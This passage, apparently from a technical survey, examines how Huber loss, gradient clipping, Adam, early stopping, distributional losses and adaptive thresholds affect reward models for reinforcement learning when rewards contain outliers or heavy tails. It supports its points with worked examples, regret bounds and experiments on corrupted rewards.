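Suppose a training batch has 256 observations, one with a residual of 1,000 and 255 with residuals of 0.1. All the residuals have the same sign, and the network's derivative is the same for every observation. Under the squared loss, the outlier contributes 1,000 and the other observations contribute 25.5 in total, so the outlier supplies 97.5% of the batch gradient. Under a Huber loss with δ = 1, the outlier contributes 1 and the others still contribute 25.5, so its share is 3.8%.

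These figures assume equal derivatives. If the network is 100 times more sensitive at the outlier, the outlier's share under the Huber loss rises to 80%. The figures also depend on the signs of the residuals. Late in training, the residuals of good data have mixed signs and mostly cancel. If 128 of them are +0.1 and 127 are −0.1, they add up to only 0.1, and the outlier's contribution of 1 makes up 91% of the total. In this case, the Huber loss makes the outlier's contribution a thousand times smaller than under the squared loss, but does not limit its share of the batch gradient.

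### Clipping gradients instead of changing the loss

Many training programs already clip gradients by computing the average gradient of the batch and, if its norm exceeds a limit τ, scaling it down to τ. This prevents very large steps, but it multiplies every observation's contribution by the same number, so the outlier's share stays at 97.5% and it still largely determines the step's direction. In the example, with a network derivative of size 1, the average gradient is 4.0, and clipping it at 1 shrinks the good data's contribution to a quarter of what it was.

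Per-sample clipping instead limits each observation's gradient before averaging. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) show in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* that for a linear classifier trained on one example at a time, clipping amounts to using a Huber-like loss whose threshold depends on the input. They find that this does not, in general, protect a classifier from flipped labels. For linear regression with squared loss, *Private Gradient Descent for Linear Regression* (2024) gives the threshold for observation i as τ/‖xᵢ‖.

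Because per-sample clipping depends on the input, it protects against bad inputs better than the ordinary Huber loss does. In the contact-force example, one glitched reading of 100 left the Huber fit with a weight near zero. Clipping each observation's gradient at 0.5 limits the glitched reading's gradient to that size, and the gradients of the nine good observations balance it at a weight of 0.944, close to the correct value of 1.

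In a neural network, ‖∇r̂(x)‖ changes as the parameters change, so per-sample clipping is no longer equivalent to using a fixed loss. *When Momentum Helps Polyak–Ruppert Averaging* (2026) identifies estimating a centre and least squares as two important cases in which clipped gradients are still the gradients of some loss. In any network, per-sample clipping still limits the whole product ψ(e) · ∇r̂(x), whereas the Huber loss limits only ψ(e).

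Nobile and Grohs (2026), in *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, compared per-sample and batch clipping by training an image classifier, AlexNet, on CIFAR-100. Test accuracy was 58.0% without clipping, 58.8% with batch clipping and 64.6% with per-sample clipping. Training was about 1.3 times slower with per-sample clipping than with batch clipping. The batch limit was so high that it affected only 0.13% of the gradients, but other limits did not help either. The experiment had no deliberately added errors, and the accompanying proofs assume that the unclipped gradients are correct on average, so the results concern heavy-tailed data more than corrupted data.

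Nobile and Grohs also tried clipping the average gradient of each small group of examples when training a language model, a compromise that needs less computation. This slightly improved the final loss at all three learning rates they tried. The table shows each method applied to the batch of 256, with all limits set to 1 and a network derivative of size 1.

| Method | Outlier's part of the average gradient | Part of the other 255 | Outlier's share |
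|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | 3.91 | 0.100 | 97.5% |
| Squared loss, batch gradient clipped | 0.975 | 0.025 | 97.5% |
| Squared loss, groups of 8 clipped | 0.031 | 0.097 | 24% |
| Squared loss, each observation clipped | 0.004 | 0.100 | 3.8% |
| Huber loss | 0.004 | 0.100 | 3.8% |
| Absolute loss | 0.004 | 0.996 | 0.4% |

A fixed limit on the gradient can also slow convergence. In the linear regressions in *Robust Stochastic Optimization via Gradient Quantile Clipping* (2023), constant clipping was robust but converged slowly, while corrupted data strongly affected the Huber estimators.

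### What Adam changes

Most engineers train reward models with the Adam optimiser rather than plain gradient descent. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and takes a step proportional to m/√v. At each step, m usually retains 90% of its old value and v retains 99.9%.

Adam's steps are proportional to m/√v, which stays the same if every gradient is multiplied by ten. If a lower threshold shrinks every gradient equally, it therefore has almost no effect on Adam's steps, but it shrinks the steps of plain gradient descent by the same factor.

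Adam also limits the jump after an outlier. Suppose every batch has given a parameter a gradient of 0.1 until one batch contains an outlier. Under the squared loss, that batch's gradient is 4.0, forty times the usual one, but Adam's step is only 3.0 times the usual one. No outlier, however large, could raise this factor above 3.2. But the outlier also affects later steps. It stays in m, the running average of gradients, for a few dozen steps. It stays much longer in v, the running average of squared gradients, which shrinks later steps by about 38%. Half of the excess in v remains after 700 batches. Under the Huber loss with δ = 1, the same batch's gradient is 0.104, and Adam's step changes by less than 1%.

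Adam receives only the average gradient over the batch, so it cannot reduce an outlier's share of that average. If one reward in 256 is corrupted, most batches of 256 contain an outlier. Adam's steps then settle at a normal size but point mainly in the direction of the outliers' gradients. The Huber loss can correct this direction, because when an outlier's gradient opposes that of the other 255 observations, the batch gradient has the right sign under the Huber loss and the wrong sign under the squared loss. Werner makes a similar argument about Rprop, an older optimiser that uses only the sign of the average gradient. Under the Huber loss, a single outlier cannot control that sign, but a large group of outliers can.

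### Memorising outliers

The estimate of 1.056 depended on the model having to give one prediction for all ten rewards. In continuous control, a robot almost never returns to exactly the same joint angles and velocities, so a large enough network can give every observation its own prediction and fit the outlier exactly. Squared, absolute and Huber losses all allow this, because each reaches its minimum of zero when every residual is zero.

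A simplified example shows how long the Huber loss can delay fitting a bad reward. The model has a separate parameter for each observation and is trained by gradient descent with a step size of 0.1. Under the squared loss, a bad reward's residual of 1,000 shrinks by a tenth at each update and falls below 1 after 66 updates. Under the Huber loss with δ = 1, the residual shrinks by 0.1 per update and takes 9,990 updates to reach 1. A good observation with an initial residual of 1 gets down to 0.1 in 22 updates under either loss. The Huber loss therefore leaves a long period in which the model has learned the good rewards but barely moved towards the bad one. Real networks share parameters between observations, so the actual numbers will differ.

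Werner turns the argument into a theorem. If the output and the loss are both unbounded and the loss gradient doesn't fall back to zero, one corrupted reward can make the weights grow without limit, so the breakdown point is 1/n. This holds even with a bounded gradient, because the outlier adds a constant push at every step and the theorem sets no limit on the number of steps. The proof ignores the opposing pull of the other data. This is reasonable for a network that can fit each point separately, but not for a very small model, such as one that outputs a single constant, for which the Huber estimator has a breakdown point of one half.

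The result changes if training trims the gradients, discarding the largest in each epoch and averaging only the h smallest. Werner proves that the breakdown point is then (n − h + 1)/n. With 100 observations and 75 gradients kept, an adversary would need to corrupt 26 observations.

Werner also ran simulations on 150 to 1,000 training points, replacing 10%, 25% or 40% of the responses with values around 10, 100 or 1,000. The networks had either two hidden layers of ten units or ten hidden layers of five. In some settings, the test error under the squared loss was more than a million times that of the more robust losses. The Huber loss, with δ reset at each iteration to the median absolute residual, performed very well when the responses were first rescaled to between 0 and 1 and the hidden units were logistic. Without rescaling, outliers clearly worsened its performance. Squared loss with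 a quarter or half of the observations trimmed was competitive throughout. Tukey's loss was disappointing because the network's gradient was often zero, and some runs stopped after one or two epochs. The averages include only runs that converged, so they make losses that often failed look better than they were.

Classification experiments also show that robust losses slow memorisation without always preventing it. *Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) finds that changing only the loss can greatly change how much a network memorises randomly labelled data. In *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026), networks trained with existing robust losses improved quickly at first, but under several kinds of noise their accuracy later stalled or fell as they fitted the wrong labels.

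The Huber loss sometimes has no advantage over the squared loss in linear models with many parameters. In *Asymptotic Characterisation of Robust Empirical Risk Minimisation Performance*, Vilucchio, Troiani and colleagues (2023) calculate the exact error of regularised linear regression when the number of inputs grows in proportion to the number of observations. They find that for some combinations of settings, even the best possible Huber loss does no better.

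### Early stopping

If a network learns the correct labels first, engineers can stop training before it fits the wrong ones. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) prove in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* that this works for a wide network with one hidden layer, trained with squared loss. They assume that the inputs form tight clusters and that all inputs in a cluster have the same correct label. With two classes labelled −1 and 1, up to a quarter of the labels in each cluster may be wrong. After a limited number of steps, the network's output for every training point is closer to the correct label than to any other. Fitting the wrong labels would require the weights to move much further from their starting values, which takes many more steps. In an experiment on handwritten digits, a network stopped early recovered nearly all the true training labels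 when half of them were corrupted.

The proof requires labels between −1 and 1, so it does not cover extreme rewards. Nearby observations share most of their gradients, so a network trained with squared loss first learns roughly the average of each cluster. A classifier can recover the true label by rounding that average to the nearest label, but a reward model has no fixed set of correct values to round to. If the ten rewards came from ten nearly identical states, a network stopped early would predict about 2.0 under the squared loss and about 1.056 under the Huber loss with δ = 0.5. The two methods work best together because early stopping keeps the network from fitting the outlier individually, and the Huber loss limits the outlier's effect on predictions for nearby states.

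Newer results cast doubt on whether large networks need early stopping. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled photographs of cats and dogs and 1,400 photographs of cars with random labels. The small and shallow networks became worse at telling cats from dogs as they fitted the random labels, but the larger, deeper convolutional networks did best after fitting every one. The pattern held when the randomly labelled photographs were of cats and dogs instead of cars. For kernel methods, a simpler class of models, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová prove that either result can occur, depending on the balance between the part of the model that learns the shared rule and the part that fits individual points.

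It is unclear which case applies to reward models for simulated robots. Many are small and shallow (those of Blondé and colleagues have two hidden layers of 256 units), which suggests that stopping training early would help. The random labels in these experiments were no larger than the correct ones, so fitting them may be much less harmful than fitting a reward of 1,001.

Choosing when to stop training does not require clean data, at least in classification. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), choosing the stopping point with 1,000 noisily labelled validation examples lowered accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points at noise rates from 20% to 80%. For rewards, the validation metric must also be robust to outliers. If 999 validation residuals are 0.1 and one is 1,000, the mean squared error is about 1,000, and the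 good data contribute only about 0.01. Shifting the prediction for the outlier by 0.01 changes the mean by 0.02, which is more than the good data's entire contribution. The median absolute residual avoids this problem.

Werner warns against giving early stopping too much credit. A network stopped immediately after initialisation would have learned nothing, so it would resist any outlier.

### Turning regression into classification

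Another way to bound the gradient is to predict a distribution over possible rewards instead of a single number. The designer divides a range [a, b] into N bins. The network outputs one number per bin, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_N into probabilities

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The predicted reward is the average of the bin centres, weighted by these probabilities. Training also needs a target distribution p for each observed reward, and there are two common choices.

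A two-hot target divides the probability between the two nearest bin centres so that their weighted average equals the reward. If those centres are 0.5 and 0.6, a reward of 0.53 gives a probability of 0.7 to the first bin and 0.3 to the second.

The histogram loss spreads the target more widely. *Improving Regression Performance with Distributional Losses* (Imani and White, 2018) centers a Gaussian with standard deviation σ on the observed reward, truncates it at *a* and *b*, and assigns each bin the probability that falls inside it.

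In both cases the loss is the cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ. Because the target probabilities add up to 1, this equals log Σ exp(zⱼ) − Σ pᵢzᵢ, and its derivative with respect to zᵢ is qᵢ − pᵢ, the predicted probability minus the target probability. The squared length of this gradient is

‖q − p‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖p‖² − 2 Σ qᵢpᵢ ≤ 1 + 1 − 0 = 2,

since the squares of probabilities that add up to 1 cannot add up to more than 1. The loss therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2, about 1.41, in the logits. The gradient approaches this limit when the network is certain of one bin and the target lies entirely in another.

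As with the Huber loss, the gradient for the network's parameters also depends on the network's derivatives. Imani and White bound this gradient by the product of Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ|, which never exceeds 2, and a term for the network's sensitivity. Under the squared loss, the sensitivity term multiplies |e| instead.

Blondé and colleagues derive a different bound for the histogram loss, √(1 + (C/σ)²), where C is the bin width times √((N − 1)/2π). With their default of 21 bins on [−1, 1], the bound is about 3.5 at σ = 0.05 and 1.2 at σ = 0.25. They conclude that the constant can grow without limit as σ shrinks, so they advise against small values of σ. With these bins, their bound is looser than √2 when σ is below about 0.17, because the proof replaces nearly all the target probabilities with the largest one, even though they can't all be that large at once. The √2 bound doesn't depend on σ, so a small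 σ can't make the gradient in the logits explode.

Their advice is still sound, for a reason the theorem doesn't cover. In *Noise-Guided Transport*, the target is the output of the frozen network f† and changes with the input, so the slope of the loss with respect to the target also matters. That slope is −Σ pᵢ′(t) zᵢ, where pᵢ′(t) is the rate at which bin i's target probability changes as the target t moves. Away from the ends of the range, some bins gain probability at a total rate of at most 0.4/σ, and others lose it at the same rate. The slope is therefore at most 0.4/σ times the difference between the largest and smallest logits. If the logits lie between −5 and 5, the limit is 80 at σ = 0.05 and 16 at σ = 0.25. A small σ can make the learned reward change abruptly between similar states. In an ordinary reward model, a small σ makes the training gradient more sensitive to small noise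 in the observed reward.

A bounded gradient in the logits does not make the prediction robust. If a flexible network is trained on the ten rewards at one state, cross-entropy is lowest when q equals the average of the ten target distributions. With two-hot targets and a range wide enough to include 11, the mean of q is 2.0, the same as under the squared loss. The outlier's bin receives only a tenth of the probability, but it is far enough away to move the mean by a whole unit. The median of q would instead be near 1.

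The range [a, b] provides the main protection. If it runs from −20 to 20 and the program clips every reward to it, an outlier of 1,001 counts as 20 and the prediction is 2.9 instead of 101. Blondé and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator of the target probabilities to keep the computation stable. If a reward model reused their code without clipping, this constant would give a reward far outside the range a target probability of zero in every bin. The reward would then produce no gradient and have no effect on training, much as under Tukey's loss.

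## Theory for decisions: bias when large rewards are real

The extreme rewards in the examples so far were errors, so it was best for them to move the prediction as little as possible. A real extreme reward has to count in full, because an agent maximises its expected return, which is a mean. Minimising the Huber loss usually gives a value between the mean and the median. Under skewed noise, a Huber fit with a fixed threshold therefore has a bias that more data cannot remove, and this bias can change which action looks best.

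### A rare reward that reverses the ranking

Suppose action A gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0, while action B always gives 0.2. A's mean reward is 0.5, so A is the better choice. With δ = 1, each reward of 10 adds 1 to the sum of A's clipped residuals, and each 0 subtracts the fitted value θ. The Huber fit sets this sum to zero, so 0.05 × 1 = 0.95θ and θ ≈ 0.053. B's fit is 0.2 under any of these losses. An agent that relies on the Huber fits therefore picks B and loses an average of 0.3 per decision, which is 60% of A's mean reward.

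More data makes the Huber fit's mistake more certain. After 100 tries of A, the fit exceeds 0.2 only if at least 17 of them pay, which happens about once in 100,000 samples, and the chance of exceeding 0.2 goes to zero as the sample grows. The plain average is 0.2 or less in about 12% of samples of 100 tries, because too few payments have turned up, but more data reduces the chance of this error to zero.

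Beyond the threshold, the size of the reward again makes no difference to the fit. If A's large reward were 1,000 instead of 10, its mean would be 50 and its Huber fit still 0.053. Rare large losses also have little effect on the fit. An action that usually gives a reward of 1 but gives −100 with probability 0.02 has a mean of −1.02 and a Huber fit of 0.98.

These errors add up over an episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.447 at every step can become an error of 44.7 in the return.

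If the rewards of all actions have the same skewed noise around different means, the Huber fits all shift by the same amount and their ranking does not change. The ranking can reverse when some actions have more skewed rewards than others, as with A and B. Even a uniform shift can matter if the agent can end the episode early, because each extra step then adds the same error.

### Letting the threshold grow with the data

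Huber's minimax theorem avoids this problem by assuming symmetric contamination. Sun, Zhou and Fan (2017), in *Adaptive Huber Regression*, point out that an estimate using the usual fixed threshold δ, set for 95% efficiency, does not converge to the mean when the noise is asymmetric. They therefore raise δ as the sample grows. *A New Perspective on Robust M-Estimation* (2017) uses the same idea for testing many hypotheses at once.

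The theory assumes that the noise e may be heavy-tailed but has mean zero and a finite moment E|e|^(1+ε) for some 0 < ε ≤ 1. In this literature, ε describes the tails, not the share of contaminated data. The variance is finite at ε = 1 but may be infinite below that, and smaller values of ε allow more extreme rewards.

A larger threshold δ reduces bias because clipping discards only the part of a residual e beyond δ. Wherever |e| > δ, |e| is at most |e|^(1+ε)/δ^ε, so the average amount discarded is at most E|e|^(1+ε)/δ^ε. The bias bound of Sun and colleagues for linear regression has the same form. Doubling δ halves the bound when the variance is finite (ε = 1), but lowers it by only 29% when ε = ½.

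Raising δ also allows large estimation errors again. Sun and colleagues find how fast δ should grow to balance these errors against the bias, and prove that the resulting error is the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

| Tail of the noise | Threshold grows as | Error shrinks as | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 (finite variance) | n^(1/2) | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
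| ε = 1/2 | n^(2/3) | n^(−1/3) | 8 times as much |
| ε = 1/4 | n^(4/5) | n^(−1/5) | 32 times as much |

When the variance is finite, the squared loss achieves the same rate as the Huber loss, and the Huber loss helps only with unlucky samples. If nothing else is known about the data, a guarantee for the plain average that may fail for one in 10,000 samples allows errors of up to 100 standard errors. For Gaussian data, the bound would be about 4 standard errors. The adaptive Huber estimator has a Gaussian-type guarantee, up to constants, even when the data are not Gaussian.

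For action A, whose rewards have a standard deviation σ of 2.18, the smallest threshold in the theorem is σ√(n/t). The constant t sets the permitted chance of failure, which is at most 3e^(−t) for a single parameter, or 2% at t = 5. Used exactly as stated, this threshold passes 3.8 after 16 rewards, the point at which A's fit overtakes B's 0.2. After 95 rewards it reaches 9.5, where A's fit equals the mean, and a corrupted reward of −1,000 would still affect the fit no more than a residual of −9.5. After a million rewards the threshold is 975, and the corrupted reward has almost its full effect. One such reward in a million does little harm, but a steady 1% of them would ruin the estimate. Letting the threshold grow handles heavy tails but gives up much of the protection against corruption.

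Sun and colleagues suggest choosing the constant by cross-validation. A robust validation score, such as the median absolute residual, would undo the remedy because it can favor a biased model. For action A, that score is 0 for a model that predicts 0 and 0.5 for a model that predicts the correct mean.

### Regret bounds for linear rewards

A bandit problem is the simplest setting for choosing actions from estimated rewards, because in each round the agent picks an action and receives a reward, and no state carries over to the next round. Regret is the total expected reward that the agent loses by not always choosing the best action.

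*Tackling Heavy-Tailed Rewards in Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) studies linear bandits, where the expected reward is a weighted sum of d known features. It assumes that the heavy-tail condition holds with a known ε and that the algorithm receives the size of the noise moment with each reward. The algorithm fits the weights by adaptive Huber regression, keeps a set of weights consistent with the data, and picks the action with the highest predicted reward under the most favourable weights in that set.

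Each observation has its own threshold, proportional to (√(1 + w²)/w) · t^((1−ε)/(2(1+ε))), where t is the round and w measures how unfamiliar the action's features are. An observation about an unfamiliar action can change the fit a lot, so it gets a lower threshold. If the agent keeps repeating one action, w shrinks roughly as 1/√t and the threshold grows as t^(1/(1+ε)), the same rate as in the regression theory.

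Over T rounds, the total regret is at most of order d · T^(1/(1+ε)), ignoring logarithms, so the average regret per round is at most of order d · T^(−ε/(1+ε)). Halving this average bound takes four times as many rounds at ε = 1 and eight times as many at ε = ½. As ε approaches zero, the bound on total regret becomes linear in T and no longer guarantees any learning. A finer bound depends on the actual noise and falls to order d when there is none.

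Huang and colleagues call this rate optimal in the worst case. *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Tajdini, Scarlett and Jamieson, 2025) shows that it is optimal in T but not in d. Shao and colleagues (2018) proved the lower bound behind the claim using noise whose moment grows with d. When the moment is fixed, Tajdini and colleagues improve the dependence on d for every ε below 1 by using a different estimator. For ε = ½ and 100 features, the factor of 100 drops to about 46, while their lower bound has a factor of about 22. The hard cases in these proofs resemble action A, which gives a large reward with small probability and zero otherwise.

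Computation is another obstacle. Adaptive Huber regression goes back over all past data in every round, whereas the squared loss has a closed-form solution that a program can update after each reward. In *Heavy-Tailed Linear Bandits*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replace the full fit with one gradient-based update on the newest reward and keep the same regret bound. This is closer to how engineers train neural networks. The researchers also explain why the main alternative, the median of several block averages, does not carry over easily. Existing versions for linear bandits need a fixed set of actions and repeated tries of each, which a walking robot can't provide.

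Huang and colleagues extend their method to tasks with states, in which both the expected rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in known features. This part of the theory comes closest to a reward model. The algorithm learns the rewards separately, with the Huber loss, and learns the values of next states with a weighted squared loss. For K episodes of H steps, the regret is at most of order

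d · H · K^(1/(1+ε)) + d · √(H³K),

where the first term comes from learning the rewards and the second from learning the transitions. They prove a lower bound of the same form. It builds on the construction of Shao and colleagues, so its dependence on d probably needs the same correction.

At ε = 1, the whole bound has the same order as for bounded rewards, so a finite variance is enough. For smaller ε, the reward term dominates once there are enough episodes, and Huang and colleagues conclude that learning the rewards is then the main difficulty. But ignoring constants and logarithms, the reward term only becomes the larger one when the number of episodes K exceeds H^((1+ε)/(1−ε)). With H = 1,000 steps per episode, this is about 32,000 episodes at ε = 0.2 and a billion at ε = 0.5.

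### Outliers and heavy tails together

In the results so far, every extreme reward was real. *Online Estimation and Inference for Robust Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Tu and colleagues, 2023) allows real and false extremes in the same data. Its method estimates the value function of a fixed policy, not a reward model, from a single stream of experience. There are finitely many states, and the value function is approximately linear in bounded features. The method applies the pseudo-Huber loss to the temporal-difference error, which is the difference between the current state's estimated value and the sum of the reward and the next state's discounted value.

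Their noise model has two parts. A share α of the errors comes from arbitrary distributions, which an adversary may adapt to past data. The rest have a finite moment of order 1 + ε, where ε may now exceed 1. The bound on the estimation error contains

α · δ + δ^(−min(ε, 2)),

along with terms for ordinary sampling error and the starting point. The first part is the pull of the outliers, and it grows with the threshold. The second is the bias from clipping real rewards, and it shrinks. With 1% outliers, ε = 2 and all constants set to 1, a threshold of 5 gives 0.05 + 0.04. A threshold of 1 gives 0.01 + 1, and a threshold of 50 gives 0.5 + 0.0004.

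If the threshold grows with the data, the share of outliers must therefore fall. When δ grows as n^(1/3) and ε is at least 2, the estimate converges if the number of outliers grows more slowly than n^(2/3), and it reaches the best possible rate if the number grows more slowly than n^(1/6). For a million observations, these limits are on the order of 10,000 and 10. Without outliers, the rates match those of Sun and colleagues up to logarithmic factors, even though consecutive states depend on each other.

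Liu and colleagues tested the trade-off in FrozenLake, a grid game that gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. They replaced a small share of the rewards with random numbers between 0 and 100 and measured how well the method's confidence intervals covered the true value. Large thresholds worked better with few outliers and worse with many, as expected from the bound.

Another test used hospital records of sepsis patients, with about 279,000 observations. The reward at the end of each stay reflects whether the patient died in hospital and is much larger than the other rewards, so the heavy tail consists of the outcomes that matter most. The robust method gave narrower confidence intervals than a standard competitor, but the true values are unknown, so the intervals could still be centred on a biased value. The competitor also used a different optimiser, so the loss may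 not explain the whole difference.

### Nonlinear rewards

A neural reward model is not linear in known features. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) bring the theory closer to this case in *Nonlinear Bandit*. They first treat generalised linear bandits, in which the expected reward is a known increasing function of a linear score. An extended Huber loss with a growing threshold again gives regret of order d · T^(1/(1+ε)).

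For a general nonlinear reward, the algorithm divides the action space into cells, fits a generalised linear model in each and splits a cell after exploring it enough. The proof assumes that the model's parameters change smoothly across the space, that the same single action is best in every round, and that the expected reward falls at some minimum rate with distance from that action. Under these assumptions, the regret grows more slowly than T if ε exceeds (d + 1)/(d + 5).

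These conditions are demanding in continuous control. With the six motor torques of HalfCheetah, ε must exceed 0.64, which rules out very heavy tails. Even with finite variance, if the reward falls off quadratically around the best action, the bound grows as T^(11/12), so halving the average loss could take 4,096 times as many rounds. The bound may be loose, since Zheng and colleagues have no matching lower bound, but for now it guarantees little more than eventual learning. It also applies only to a single fixed situation, whereas a robot's best action changes with its state.

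### Absolute error as a yardstick

*Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model's mean absolute error bounds the shortfall of the policy it produces more tightly than root mean squared error does, which seems to favour the absolute loss.

Let r(a) be the expected reward of action a in some state and r̂(a) the model's prediction. Let a* be the best action and â the one with the highest prediction. The shortfall from choosing â is

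r(a*) − r(â) = [r(a*) − r̂(a*)] + [r̂(a*) − r̂(â)] + [r̂(â) − r(â)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because â has the highest prediction. The shortfall is therefore at most the sum of the absolute prediction errors at a* and â. Averaging over states bounds the average shortfall by the sum of the two mean absolute errors, which never exceed the root mean squared errors and can be much smaller. For example, if a model is wrong by 1 in one state out of 100 and exact elsewhere, its mean absolute error is 0.01 and its root mean squared error is 0.1.

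The errors in this argument are distances from the expected reward, whereas the absolute loss measures distances from observed rewards. These two measures can rank predictions in opposite orders. For action A, a prediction of 0.5 equals the expected reward, but its average distance from the observed rewards is 0.95. A prediction of 0 is wrong by 0.5, yet it has a lower absolute loss because its average distance from the observed rewards is only 0.5. Ayoub and colleagues advise against the absolute loss because choosing actions by their median rewards is typically suboptimal.

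They recommend the log-loss instead. For a reward y scaled to [0, 1] and a prediction f, the loss is −y log f − (1 − y) log(1 − f), which is the cross-entropy for a two-hot target with bin centres at 0 and 1. Like other two-hot losses, it has a bounded gradient in the logits and still learns the mean, but it requires the range of the rewards to be known.

Ayoub and colleagues construct a case in which the squared loss does worse than the log-loss. In 10,000 observations, a common state always gives a reward of 0.99995, and a rare state, with probability 1 in 10,000, gives 0 or 1 with equal chance. The learner chooses between the true model and a wrong model that predicts 0 in the rare state and about 0.0033 too little in the common one. With a probability of at least 18%, the rare state appears once and gives 0. The true model, which predicts 0.5 there, then has a squared error of 0.25, while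 the wrong model's errors across all the common observations total only 0.11, so a learner using the squared loss chooses the wrong model. Under the log-loss, the wrong model's loss is 0.69 lower than the true model's in the rare state but about 31 higher in the common one, so the learner chooses the true model.

The advantage is largest when the best policy earns close to the maximum reward. The upper bound on the shortfall under the log-loss then shrinks roughly as 1/n instead of 1/√n. The theorem assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that the data contain the rewards of all actions in each situation. The only experiment used value functions to balance a simulated pendulum. The log-loss led to fewer failures than the squared loss with a coarse set of features, but the results were similar with a finer set. Neither the theorem nor the experiment, which had no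 corrupted rewards, addresses robustness to outliers.

Averaging quantiles is another way to estimate the mean with bounded updates. *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (Rowland, Tang and colleagues, 2023) analyses an algorithm that learns m quantiles of the return, using only the signs of the errors, and then averages the quantiles. For bounded rewards, the bias of this average shrinks at least as fast as 1/m. In small simulated problems with 128 quantiles, the algorithm estimated mean returns better than the standard method when rewards had the heaviest tails, but far worse when everything was deterministic.

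If a reward model used the same idea for action A, 5 quantiles would all be 0 and miss the payment, while the average of 20 quantiles would be exactly 0.5 and the average of 128 would be 0.47. With m quantiles, extreme rewards on one side affect the average only if they make up more than about 1/(2m) of the data. The number of quantiles therefore limits how rare an extreme reward can be and still count, whereas δ limits its size.

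### Choosing the threshold

A small δ is safe when the noise is symmetric around the expected reward, however heavy its tails. In *Breaking the Moments Condition Barrier*, Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2021) study symmetric noise so heavy-tailed that its mean may not exist, as with the Cauchy distribution. They take the medians of small groups of rewards and average them, which gives nearly the same regret as with light-tailed noise. For instance, the median of 80 Cauchy errors lies within 4 of zero with a probability above 99.98%. Sensor jitter that errs equally in both directions is a practical example of symmetric noise.

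A small δ is harmful when large rewards or penalties are real, rare and mostly on one side. Examples are sparse bonuses for finishing a task, rare high rewards in HalfCheetah and contact penalties in Humanoid. In Humanoid, a Huber model would underestimate the penalty for hard landings and so favour a gait that includes them.

Many data sets contain both real extreme values and errors. The table shows the fit for action A, first with clean rewards and then with 1% of its rewards replaced by −1,000. The correct value is 0.5 throughout.

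| Threshold δ | Fit, clean rewards | Fit, 1% corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 0.263 | 0.210 |
| 9.5 | 0.500 | 0.399 |
| 20 | 0.500 | 0.298 |
| 50 | 0.500 | −0.005 |
| none (squared loss) | 0.500 | −9.505 |

Any threshold δ between about 4.8 and 29.7 ranks A above B in the corrupted data, and the best one is close to the largest real residual. An engineer who knows the range of true rewards can therefore start with a δ of about that size. Clipping the rewards themselves to the known range, here 0 to 10, and using the squared loss does even better in this case, with a fit of 0.495.

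When the range is unknown, the clipped residuals can be used to check how far clipping has shifted the estimate. In a group of similar situations, the difference between the plain average and the Huber fit equals the average amount that clipping removed. For action A with δ = 1, clipping removes 8.95 from one reward in twenty, which produces the gap of 0.447. A large gap means that clipping removed much more on one side than the other, which is a reason to look at the individual observations.

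## Experiments with reward predictors trained on corrupted rewards

The most direct test of a reward model under noise is to corrupt the rewards of a simulated task, train the model on them, and give the agent the model's predictions instead of the observed rewards. Researchers have run such tests with the squared loss and cross-entropy, but apparently never with the Huber loss. Most of the noise they added was too mild or too tightly bounded to require the Huber loss. The results are therefore better evidence about when a reward model helps than about which robust loss to use.

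### Averaging out the noise

Romoff and colleagues justify their reward predictor by its effect on variance. The value function's training target is r + γV(s′), where s′ is the next state, and its variance is

var(r) + var(γV(s′)) + 2 cov(r, γV(s′)).

If the agent has seen the same transition N times and replaces r with the average of the N rewards, the terms var(r) and 2 cov(r, γV(s′)) shrink to 1/N. The variance therefore falls whenever their original sum is positive. The sum is always positive when a noisy reward depends only on the state and action, because the covariance is then zero.

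For a simulated robot, a neural network has to do this averaging across similar transitions. Romoff and colleagues trained one with squared loss alongside proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves the policy in small, limited steps. The network received the state, the action and the next state. When it received only the state, the return on Reacher without any noise was −99.9, compared with −6.5 when it also received the action and −43.1 for random movements. Reacher penalises large torques, and that part of the reward is effectively noise to a network that doesn't receive the torques.

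An untrained predictor also gives poor rewards, and some early runs diverged. The researchers solved this by blending the predictions with the observed rewards during roughly the first fifth of training.

The experiments covered Hopper, Walker2d, Reacher and HalfCheetah, with ten runs of a million steps on each. The reward predictor was compared with the better of two baselines, plain PPO and a version whose value network also predicted the reward as a side task. Without noise, the predictor lowered performance by an average of 7.6%. With Gaussian noise, it raised performance by 29% at a standard deviation of 0.1 and by 176% at 0.4. When uniform draws between −1 and 1 replaced 10% of the rewards, the average gain was 84%, and when they replaced 40%, it was 557%.

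In contrast, when 60% to 80% of the rewards were blanked out (set to zero), the average gain was between −5% and 4%, and it became large only at 90% and above. Blanking multiplies the expected reward by the same factor everywhere, so the ranking of policies stays the same and plain PPO still performs well. The predictor's squared error was no smaller than that of the blanked rewards.

### What a gain of 557% measures

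The reported gain is

(return with the predictor − return of the best baseline) / |return of the best baseline − return of random actions|.

The percentage becomes very large when noise lowers the baseline's return to about that of random actions, because the denominator is then close to zero. The table shows the returns used to calculate the 557%. Its last column instead shows what share of the return lost to noise the predictor recovered.

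| Task | Random actions | Best baseline, clean | Best baseline, 40% replaced | Predictor, 40% replaced | Reported gain | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
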